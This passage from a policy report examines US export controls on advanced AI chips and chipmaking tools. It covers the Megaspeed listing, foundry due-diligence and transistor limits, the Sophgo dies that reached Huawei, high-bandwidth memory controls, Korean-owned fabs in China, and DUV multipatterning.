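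BIS could have closed that gap by adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, but it did so only on 23 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that the decision was up to the Commerce Department. The department has not explained the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, about when the trade truce with China began. A general halt to new listings may explain much of the delay, but it would not explain why BIS did nothing in the four months after its inspection.

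The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will probably refuse licences to supply them. McGuire noted that BIS had left out the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made items. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. BIS seems to be right about AI chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. The missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made data-centre equipment.

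BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips, which is much easier to show than actual diversion. The US government had announced no charges against Megaspeed by late November. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

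Bessent also asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and done enough to prevent leakage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. His supporters say Nvidia may have had no verified evidence and cannot track every product after selling it. Huang's general denial was hard to maintain after the Super Micro indictment. In November 2026 Nvidia's board set up a committee to oversee export compliance.

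### Licences for five more countries

The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. According to A&O Shearman, the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive.

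The requirement should make the simplest schemes harder. Earthmade allegedly only had to persuade manufacturers that its servers were for users in Malaysia. Under the new rule, the exporter would also have had to persuade BIS before shipping. BIS can compare applications from different sellers, so it might notice that one small company was ordering far more servers than it could house. BIS would still have to spot false leases and other forged documents like those Company-1 allegedly used.

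Exporters don't need a licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that they file monthly reports. Without this exemption, American cloud companies would need BIS's approval each time they expanded a data centre in Malaysia. Smugglers could also try to use it. Janford and Earthmade were both American companies, and a smuggler could register another in Florida, open a branch in Kuala Lumpur and claim the exemption. The monthly reports would give BIS a record of the sale, but possibly only after the chips had been sent elsewhere.

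Smugglers can also move to other countries. Two of the three transit countries that C4ADS identified, Vietnam and India, are not among the five. BIS's October 2023 rule already required a licence for exports to Vietnam, but restricted chips apparently still passed through it, although some of those shipments may have predated the rule. The Taiwan case also suggests that the trade does not depend on Malaysia and Singapore.

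Moving to a new country takes work, however, because a smuggling network needs a believable buyer there, a freight company willing to help and somewhere to store the goods. Malaysia and Singapore were convenient because they have so many real data centres that a large order did not stand out. The same order from a country with few data centres would attract more attention, but India's market is big enough to hide many such orders.

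### Inspections and penalties

The House Select Committee says that export enforcement is short of resources and that criminal violations are extremely difficult to prove. The Megaspeed case supports both points, since investigators had worked on it for two years without announcing charges. The November rule adds to BIS's workload by requiring it to handle licence applications for five more countries, monthly reports on American-owned sites and applications from data centres with Chinese tenants. The committee wants Congress to provide more staff for BIS and the Justice Department.

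The two departments cite 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also claim an 18-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, but they give no amounts, and the penalties cover all export control cases. One large settlement would be enough to produce such an increase.

Individuals who conspire to violate the Export Control Reform Act face up to 20 years in prison. For companies, the committee complains of "tight statutory caps" on civil fines. The cap is twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. A company that illegally sold $170 million of servers could therefore be fined up to $340 million, which would hurt most server makers. The low chance of being caught and the difficulty of proving what the seller knew probably weaken deterrence more than the cap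 does.

In late October 2026, anyone who could still buy an eight-chip H200 server abroad at the previous year's price would have made about $600,000, before shipping costs and bribes, by reselling it at the mainland Chinese prices CNA reported.

A bill in Congress aims to raise the chance of detection by paying informants. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026. People who gave BIS original information would receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. These provisions could have helped in the Super Micro case, where managers allegedly overruled compliance staff's attempts to stop shipments. The bill went to the House, but it is not among the measures that Eastland reported as cleared for the annual defence bill.

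### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The original version, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the department 180 days to do this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards.

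One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how quickly it responds to a trusted computer. A computer in Singapore, for example, sends a request that only that chip can respond to correctly, because the chip holds a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the response arrives within 5 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in China. A chip in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 45 milliseconds to respond.

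A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because network congestion can delay a signal from a nearby chip. A chip also can't respond if its owner keeps it off the internet, as some legitimate owners do for security. The check therefore works best for clearing chips that respond quickly, so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest.

This would have helped expose the alleged dummy servers. A copy with the right serial number might satisfy someone counting boxes in a warehouse, but it could not respond to the query. If thousands of servers supposedly in Southeast Asia had never responded, BIS would have had reason to investigate long before December 2025.

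Nvidia confirmed that month that it had built software that can indicate which country a chip is in. It offers the software to customers as an option and opposes a legal requirement. The voluntary version does little against diversion because a smuggler is unlikely to install it. A legal requirement would also leave gaps, particularly for older chips already abroad, and a chip's location does not reveal who is using it remotely.

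As of 4 December 2026, the bill was not law because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill. If they do, BIS will still have to act on the data the chips send. BIS's existing monitoring raised an alarm about Megaspeed in 2024, but the listing came two years later.

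## Chips ordered from foreign foundries under another name

A Chinese chip designer that American rules bar from using foreign foundries can still get its chips made there if another company places the order. The foundry believes the chips are that company's, but they then go to the barred designer.

A foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea prints many copies of a customer's design, called dies, on a wafer. The foundry or a specialist packaging firm then cuts the wafer apart, mounts one or more dies in a package, adds memory if the design needs it, and tests the result. A company that receives bare dies can build them into a processor that the foundry has never seen.

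### Sophgo and Huawei

Since 2020, foundries that use American technology have needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made.

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC produced nearly three million dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. Sophgo allegedly ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying the company, and BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

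Sophgo was openly Chinese. Because TSMC could lawfully make many kinds of chips for Chinese customers, the scheme had to hide only Huawei's role and, if the dies exceeded the AI chip thresholds, their performance. It did not need a shell company in another country.

The 910B uses one of these dies, and its successor, the 910C, uses two. Three million dies would be enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs, which the committee describes as generally comparable to Nvidia's H100. That would be more than seven years of output at the 200,000 a year that US officials took to be Huawei's limit in 2025. Huawei would end up with fewer than 1.5 million, because some dies fail in packaging and each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China barely produces.

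TSMC has faced a potential penalty of $1 billion, according to the committee. The fine is capped at twice the transaction value, so a penalty of that size would require at least $500 million of sales, or about $170 per die. That is a plausible price for a large die made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. A $1 billion fine would be only about 1 percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

There is no sign that TSMC has paid a penalty. In November 2026 ChinaTalk wrote "Zero consequences for three million chips", apparently about this case, and said export controls needed their "BNP Paribas moment". BNP Paribas, a French bank, agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for violating American sanctions. The comparison is a little unfair to TSMC if Sophgo deceived it, since BNP Paribas admitted to hiding the transactions itself. But a foundry has less reason to question a profitable customer if it faces no penalty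 for being deceived.

### Why foundries could not rely on their customers

To help foundries recognise AI chips, BIS told them in October 2023 to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever the customer said about its performance. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export-control thresholds. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging firm combine them.

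The foundry might not be able to check the customer's claims by looking at the design. BIS noted that contracts could forbid it to analyse the design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. The House Select Committee says TSMC is still in disputes over how to classify other Chinese AI chips, including Enflame's S60.

BIS therefore chose two properties that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and whoever packages the chip can estimate how many transistors it contains.

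### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

Under the rule that BIS issued in January 2025, a foundry or packaging firm must presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a 3A090.a chip designed for data centres. It then needs a licence wherever such chips require one. This prevents a designer from avoiding the stricter data-centre thresholds by calling its product a graphics or phone chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways.

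The first depends on the designer. BIS initially approved 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and foundries may accept these companies' statements about their own chips. Other designers can count as "authorised" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the mostly allied countries in Country Groups A:1 and A:5. They must not be located in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent there. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter along with the chips it sold them. BIS meant authorisation to be a temporary step towards approval.

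The second is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The third is for an approved packaging firm to attest that the chip meets the same limits. BIS approved 24 such firms.

The transistor count covers everything in the package, so a designer can't pass the test by putting two 20-billion-transistor dies in one package. The rule also makes bare dies much harder to obtain. If TSMC had shipped Sophgo's dies under it to a packaging firm outside the approved list, nobody could have given a valid attestation, and TSMC would have had to treat the dies as AI chips.

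The House Select Committee calls the transistor limits a "fundamental flaw". A Chinese designer could not become approved or authorised, but it could keep its chip below 30 billion transistors and use one of the other two routes. An attestation would remove the presumption, but it would not make it lawful to export a chip whose performance exceeded the thresholds. The foundry would again be relying on the customer's figures.

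### Testing the 30-billion limit

A chip below the limit of 30 billion transistors could still be an advanced AI chip, though BIS wrote that this was "very unlikely". The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or 198 for every billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 4,800 threshold.

This calculation assumes that performance falls in proportion to the number of transistors. A real designer might do slightly worse, because some circuits, such as those that connect the chip to memory, do not shrink as well. The designer would also need access to a manufacturing process as good as the H100's and the skill to match Nvidia's design.

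BIS estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. Designers rarely fill a chip that tightly, so the estimate is usually higher than the real count. The last column below assumes a maximum of 140 million transistors per square millimetre for the H100 and L4 and 90 million for the A100, which was made on an older process. These figures are rough, but they show how much the method affects the count.

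| Nvidia chip | Transistors | TPP | TPP with 30 billion real transistors | TPP with 30 billion by BIS's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 billion | 15,832 | 5,940 | 4,170 |
| A100 | 54 billion | 4,992 | 2,760 | 2,010 |
| L4 | 36 billion | 1,940 | 1,630 | 1,410 |

By BIS's count, the smaller H100 would have a TPP below 4,800. It would still need a licence for China, because chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 need one if their performance density is 5.92 or more, and shrinking a chip does not change its density. The smaller A100, with a density of about 6, would also need a licence by either count.

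The L4, a graphics chip that runs slowly to save power, gives a result much closer to what BIS seems to have intended. A version with 30 billion transistors would fall almost exactly at the 1,600 threshold. The limit is therefore reasonable for chips like the L4 but far too generous for those that devote most of their silicon to AI arithmetic, which are the main target of the controls.

A lower transistor limit could not have stopped every controlled AI chip without also stopping some phone chips. A chip that matches the H100's performance per transistor needs only about 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600. Xiaomi's 3-nanometre phone chip, the XRing O1, has 19 billion, but its TPP is only about 350 if its AI unit's 44 trillion operations per second are for 8-bit numbers.

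### What changed in November 2026

The 2025 rule seems to have had little effect on orders placed through third countries. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told ChinaTalk that the rule had not been in effect "for various arcane regulatory reasons" and that the Commerce Department had not enforced it.

BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, with its worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, probably explains this. A foundry that has to presume a chip falls under 3A090.a needs a licence only if such chips need one for that customer or destination. Without the worldwide requirement, TSMC could have presumed that a Singaporean customer's chip fell under 3A090.a and still shipped it to Singapore without a licence, even if the customer was secretly working for a Chinese designer.

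The November rule fills that gap with a separate requirement. According to National Law Review, sending a 3A090.a chip made with an advanced process to any destination now requires a licence if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

BIS also closed the two attestation routes to designers that are located in, or have their ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews, says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips, split to stay below the transistor limit, from Korean and Taiwanese foundries.

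The examples below assume that each company is honest about its owners and does not yet have BIS approval:

| Designer | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German company, German parent | authorised if it supplies the required information | same |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese company | attestation below the transistor limit | licence |
| Chinese phone maker | attestation below the transistor limit | licence |
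| Singaporean company, no foreign parent | attestation below the transistor limit | approval or licence |
| Israeli company, no foreign parent | attestation below the transistor limit | approval or licence |
| Philippine company, no foreign parent | attestation below the transistor limit | same |

### Phone chips and designers outside China

McGuire says any Chinese company ordering a chip at 14 nanometres or below now needs a licence, subject to some technical parameters, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI. He gives the example of Xiaomi, which would have to apply before TSMC could make its 3-nanometre phone chip, the XRing O1. With 19 billion transistors, the chip would have been well below the transistor limit in the 2025 rule.

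Xiaomi can still buy finished phone chips from approved designers. McGuire expects American companies such as Qualcomm to benefit, though he says that was not the purpose. Taiwan's MediaTek, which is also approved, could benefit too. If BIS readily approves applications for ordinary phone chips, Xiaomi will face mainly paperwork and delay. If BIS refuses them or takes months to decide, Chinese companies will have little reason to keep designing advanced phone chips for foreign foundries.

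The rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries, notably those in Israel, cannot become authorised, and it expects immediate disruption for any that BIS has not already approved. Israel is in Country Group D:4, so its designers have also lost the attestation routes. Unlike Chinese companies, they can still apply for approval, but a small company with a chip ready for production may not be able to wait for several US agencies to review its application.

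Small designers were the main users of the attestation routes, according to 이, so foundries and packaging firms may lose some orders. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean, including Samsung and Doosan Tesna. Their approved status is now much less useful because approved and authorised designers do not need a packaging firm's attestation, and designers in the restricted countries can no longer use one.

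### What remains open

The House Select Committee had asked for an end to all the transistor exceptions, but BIS removed them only for certain countries. A front company in the Philippines could still order a chip with just under 30 billion transistors if it hid its Chinese backers. The company would be breaking the law if the chip was really an AI chip above the thresholds, but the foundry would again be relying on the company's word.

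A front company in Germany or Taiwan might do even better, because it could pass as an authorised designer and would not have to stay below the limit. The foundry would have to complete a questionnaire about it, covering such things as whether a freight company is the final destination or anyone seems to be overpaying, but a careful front company could prepare for this. Hiding the size of its orders would be harder, since the foundry reports the quantities to BIS every quarter. An order of three million AI dies for a little-known designer should attract attention if BIS reviews the reports.

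The new rule would probably have stopped Sophgo because, as a Chinese designer, it would now need a licence for any chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, whether or not TSMC knew of Huawei's involvement. But Huawei can keep using whatever remains of the dies TSMC has already delivered, as long as it has enough memory to go with them.

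## High-bandwidth memory and Korean-owned factories in China

Huawei needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn its stock of TSMC dies into AI processors, and most of the HBM it has used came from South Korea. South Korean companies also own large memory factories in China. Until the end of 2025, those factories could receive restricted American chipmaking equipment without a licence for each order.

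### Why Huawei needed Korean memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor in the same package. Thousands of very short wires connect the two, so data moves much faster than it could from memory elsewhere on the circuit board. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight stacks totaling 128 gigabytes. With ordinary memory, its processing circuits would be idle much of the time for lack of data.

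Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western designers of AI processors, so it sold to Chinese customers. The research institute Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's 910C that found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

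### The stockpile

Before December 2024, BIS did not control HBM sold separately from a processor. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks directly, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. They say Samsung shipped 7 million of its stacks in the last month. BIS announced the control on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply, and buyers had expected it for months.

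Samsung could legally sell memory to most Chinese companies but not to Huawei, because the 2020 rule on making chips for Huawei also covers memory if the seller knows Huawei will get it. Patel and colleagues say that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei, but don't say whether Samsung knew. So Samsung's sales were probably legal, but at least some of the transfers to Huawei probably were not.

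Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if Huawei got all of the memory and wasted none. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of it and that 80 percent of the processors survived packaging. On those assumptions, the stockpile would have been enough for about 1.04 million.

Huawei used much of the memory in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by the start of 2026 Huawei had enough left for 280,000 910Cs, or 430,000 if it had used smuggled memory in place of some of this stock. Epoch AI starts from the same total of 13 million stacks as SemiAnalysis and may have taken the figure from SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently confirm that total.

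### The December 2024 control

BIS added HBM to the classification for AI chips as a new paragraph, 3A090.c. Memory falls under it if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²)

The examples below use typical speeds and approximate areas:

| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Density |
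|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 chip for graphics cards | 128 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.8 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 |
| HBM2E stack | 461 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 GB/s | 120 mm² | 6.8 |

BIS wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the rule's threshold. The rule does not match Patel and colleagues' description of it as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The difference matters because most of the Samsung HBM in the stockpile was HBM2E.

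BIS limited bandwidth density because designers could have got around a limit on bandwidth alone by surrounding a processor with a larger number of slower stacks. The control also covers memory that does not follow the industry's HBM standards, so manufacturers cannot avoid it with an unusual design.

Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea, but their factories rely on American technology. BIS applied its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing to 3A090.c, so Samsung needs an American licence to ship HBM from South Korea to China, in addition to anything South Korean law requires.

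BIS presumes it will refuse a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, but it presumes approval if, for example, a German company wants HBM for its own factory in Shanghai. A headquarters test also applies to HBM, so a seller needs a licence even to ship stacks to Malaysia if it knows they are for a Chinese company's subsidiary.

### Memory inside finished chips

The HBM control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. BIS reasoned that its existing rules for processors were enough. The HBM inside the H200s that BIS approved for China therefore enters the country lawfully. BIS was mainly worried about separate stacks, which Huawei could mount beside its own dies.

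Under the exclusion, a chip with processing power below the thresholds can generally go to China without a licence even if it carries several stacks of HBM, and a buyer might want it only for the memory. BIS closed the most obvious version of this workaround by continuing to apply the HBM controls when the attached chip is only a control interface.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* says that HBM continued to reach China after the ban. Patel and colleagues allege that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that contained HBM, so that buyers could recover the memory. The exclusion should not cover a package whose processor doesn't work, because processing could hardly be its main function. But a customs officer would struggle to tell such a package from a working one.

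The published evidence for this trade is indirect and rests largely on sharp increases in the two companies' monthly revenue, which could have had other causes and do not show where any memory went. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that the trade had stopped, because revenue had returned to normal. Epoch AI's model for 2026 nevertheless includes enough smuggled HBM for 80,000 Huawei processors. To estimate this amount, Epoch AI counts the two companies' revenue above a baseline as smuggling and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the estimate "highly speculative".

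BIS did plan for losses during packaging. A licence exception lets American and some allied companies send HBM to packaging sites in China, but only if the memory's density is below 3.3, which by the estimates above excludes HBM2E and anything newer. A Chinese-owned site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent and the exporter cannot explain why, it must tell BIS within 60 days. These checks do not show what a customer later does with the finished chips.

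### What Huawei used in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, which matches a figure reported by the Wall Street Journal. It divides them by memory source:

| Processor | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
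| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of these processors have no HBM. The 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage at which a language model processes the user's input, which depends more on processing power than on memory speed. Nvidia's H20 is stronger in memory speed than in processing power.

Patel and colleagues had predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make 1 million Ascends in 2026. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, they were wrong about the total, because Huawei found a use for slower memory that they had considered unsuitable for leading models. But they were right that HBM would be scarce, since only 750,000 of the processors have it and only 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will depend much more on Chinese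 production and smuggling in 2027.

### Chinese HBM production

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks. According to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation Nvidia uses in the H200. Alibaba's chip division and the chip designer Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* reports that none of the three companies has confirmed this, and that Samsung and SK Hynix began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024.

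*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reports that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E has been usable. Stacking makes high yields difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack has an 85 percent chance of working and being correctly attached, only about 27 percent of the stacks will work. At 95 percent, about 66 percent would work.

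CXMT also has a commercial reason not to rush into HBM. Its main business had a gross margin of almost 85 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Making HBM would take wafers away from ordinary memory, which is very profitable and much easier to make. CXMT's share prospectus does not list an HBM project. The Chinese government could still push the company to make HBM at a loss, since the whole domestic AI chip industry needs it.

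Estimates of Chinese HBM output in 2026 vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks from CXMT. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 processors, with four stacks each, would require about 1 million working stacks, plus some to cover packaging losses. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated about 7 million "dies", enough for 600,000 processors. Those figures are consistent only if "dies" means whole stacks, and they assume a yield of 70 percent, far above the reported HBM3E yield.

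The lower estimates are more believable. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Even Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, because Huawei did not plan to release the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026.

CXMT could increase its HBM output quickly if it improves its yields. SemiAnalysis forecasts, in figures that Epoch AI uses, that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Until then, foreign HBM remains valuable to China. According to Patel and colleagues, it is valuable enough that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

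### The Korean plants in China

Samsung has a plant in Xi'an that makes NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when a device is switched off. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel. Both companies make their HBM in South Korea.

The October 2022 controls could have cut these plants off from American equipment. BIS gave the two companies temporary waivers, and a year later expanded their status as "validated end users". Under this programme, which dates from 2007, a committee of officials from several US departments vets individual factories. Suppliers can then ship approved goods to those factories without applying for a licence each time.

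BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) allowed suppliers to send Samsung's Xi'an plant anything subject to the EAR that it needed to make NAND, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant anything subject to the EAR that it needed to make DRAM. The authorizations excluded extreme-ultraviolet equipment and a few other categories, and the plants could use the goods only for civil purposes. BIS also exempted the plants from some of the end-use controls that apply to advanced chip factories in China.

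BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole". "Loophole" fits poorly because BIS had vetted the factories and deliberately allowed the shipments. BIS objected that no American-owned factory in China had the same privilege, but did not claim that the Korean companies had diverted anything.

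BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated that the change would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour to fill in. The estimate leaves out the wait for BIS's reply, which would matter much more to a factory operator with a broken machine.

### Annual licences

Samsung and SK Hynix avoided most of that paperwork. In late December 2025, the US government gave each company a single licence for equipment shipments in 2026, according to two unnamed people cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. They must apply again every year from 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025). The current licences expire on 31 December 2026, and it is unclear whether BIS has approved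 replacements.

The text of such licences is normally confidential, so the best guide to their terms is the policy BIS announced in August 2025. BIS said it would let the companies operate their existing factories but not expand capacity or upgrade technology. This distinction will be hard to apply. For example, if an old machine fails and its maker sells only a faster model, the replacement keeps the factory running but also increases what it can produce. BIS will have to decide how much improvement counts as an upgrade.

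### Diversion, supply and investment

The main security concern is that equipment or knowledge could pass from the Korean-owned plants to Chinese chipmakers. Under the old status, BIS did not review each order before shipment, so it had less chance to notice a plant buying more than it needed. Large machines are difficult to divert secretly because the manufacturer's engineers usually have to install and maintain them, but spare parts are much easier to move.

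Knowledge is even easier to obtain. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT has recruited engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They do not say that any came from the plants in China, and licences for machines would not stop engineers from changing jobs. The new policy does more to limit what China would gain by seizing the plants in a crisis, because the newest equipment would not be there.

South Korea responds that the world needs the memory these plants make. BIS accepted this in 2023, when it said it had worked with Seoul to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025). South Korea's industry ministry repeated the argument when BIS withdrew the status. Analysts have generally estimated that the Xi'an plant makes 30 to 40 percent of Samsung's NAND and the Wuxi plant around 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM. A sudden halt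 would have been costly at any time, and more so during the 2026 memory shortage.

This is a strong argument for keeping the plants running, which BIS has allowed. Whether BIS should also allow upgrades is a harder question. Memory makers cut costs by fitting more data onto each wafer, so a plant that can't modernise slowly becomes less competitive, and its owner can't move it to another country. SK Hynix completed its purchase of the Dalian plant only months before BIS announced the new policy.

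Chinese memory makers would probably gain if the Korean plants fell behind. CXMT could take many of the Wuxi plant's customers. It already had 9.5 percent of worldwide DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce that Tom's Hardware cites.

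## Chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories can buy and keep running

Chinese chipmakers use much the same machines as Samsung and SK Hynix, and buy most of them legally. In 2024, five American, Dutch and Japanese companies sold $38 billion of chipmaking equipment and services in China, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. American rules block sales of many of these machines to certain companies and factories, but not to other buyers in China.

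### Why most sales need no licence

The United States requires a licence to sell anyone in China any of more than three dozen types of tool that only an advanced chip factory needs. For a much wider range of equipment, it requires a licence only if the buyer is on the Entity List or the factory makes advanced chips. For processors, BIS treats the 16/14-nanometre generation and everything newer as advanced. The nanometre figures once referred to the size of features on the chip but are now only labels, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

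The committee calls many of the less restricted machines "node-agnostic" because factories use them to make both old and new generations of chips. A wafer-cleaning machine, for example, can be used to make chips for cars or AI servers. The US government chose not to impose countrywide restrictions on these tools because it did not want to stop China from making ordinary chips.

Companies on the Entity List can still obtain equipment under licence. When BIS listed SMIC, China's largest foundry, in December 2020, it said it would normally refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and either returned the rest without a decision or was still considering them. The committee believes the approved equipment was very probably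 not the advanced kind, but SMIC may have been able to use some of it for advanced chips.

### How older machines make 7-nanometre chips

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. In one exposure they can print lines as close as about 80 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre, but the finest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip has to be about 40 nanometres apart.

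A factory can close that gap by exposing the layer twice. It prints one set of lines 80 nanometres apart, then shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres and prints a second set between them. Finer patterns take more exposures, or extra rounds of adding and etching away thin layers of material. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines in 2018, before it adopted extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which can print such lines in one exposure.

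Each extra exposure takes time, and an alignment error of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. SMIC also uses immersion machines from the Dutch company ASML to make 7-nanometre chips, but its yields have remained weak, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Hua Hong readies 7 nm AI chip*. ASML told the committee that the yield from using its best immersion machines for 5- or 3-nanometre chips "would likely be economically unjustifiable". That would deter an ordinary foundry, but a state-supported Chinese foundry whose customers cannot buy enough Nvidia chips might accept the cost.

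ASML's NXT:1980i is the most important machine here. Chinese factories can use it to make 28-nanometre chips, which the controls don't restrict, or 7-nanometre chips, which they are meant to prevent. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three better immersion machines to all of China, but most Chinese buyers could still order the NXT:1980i.

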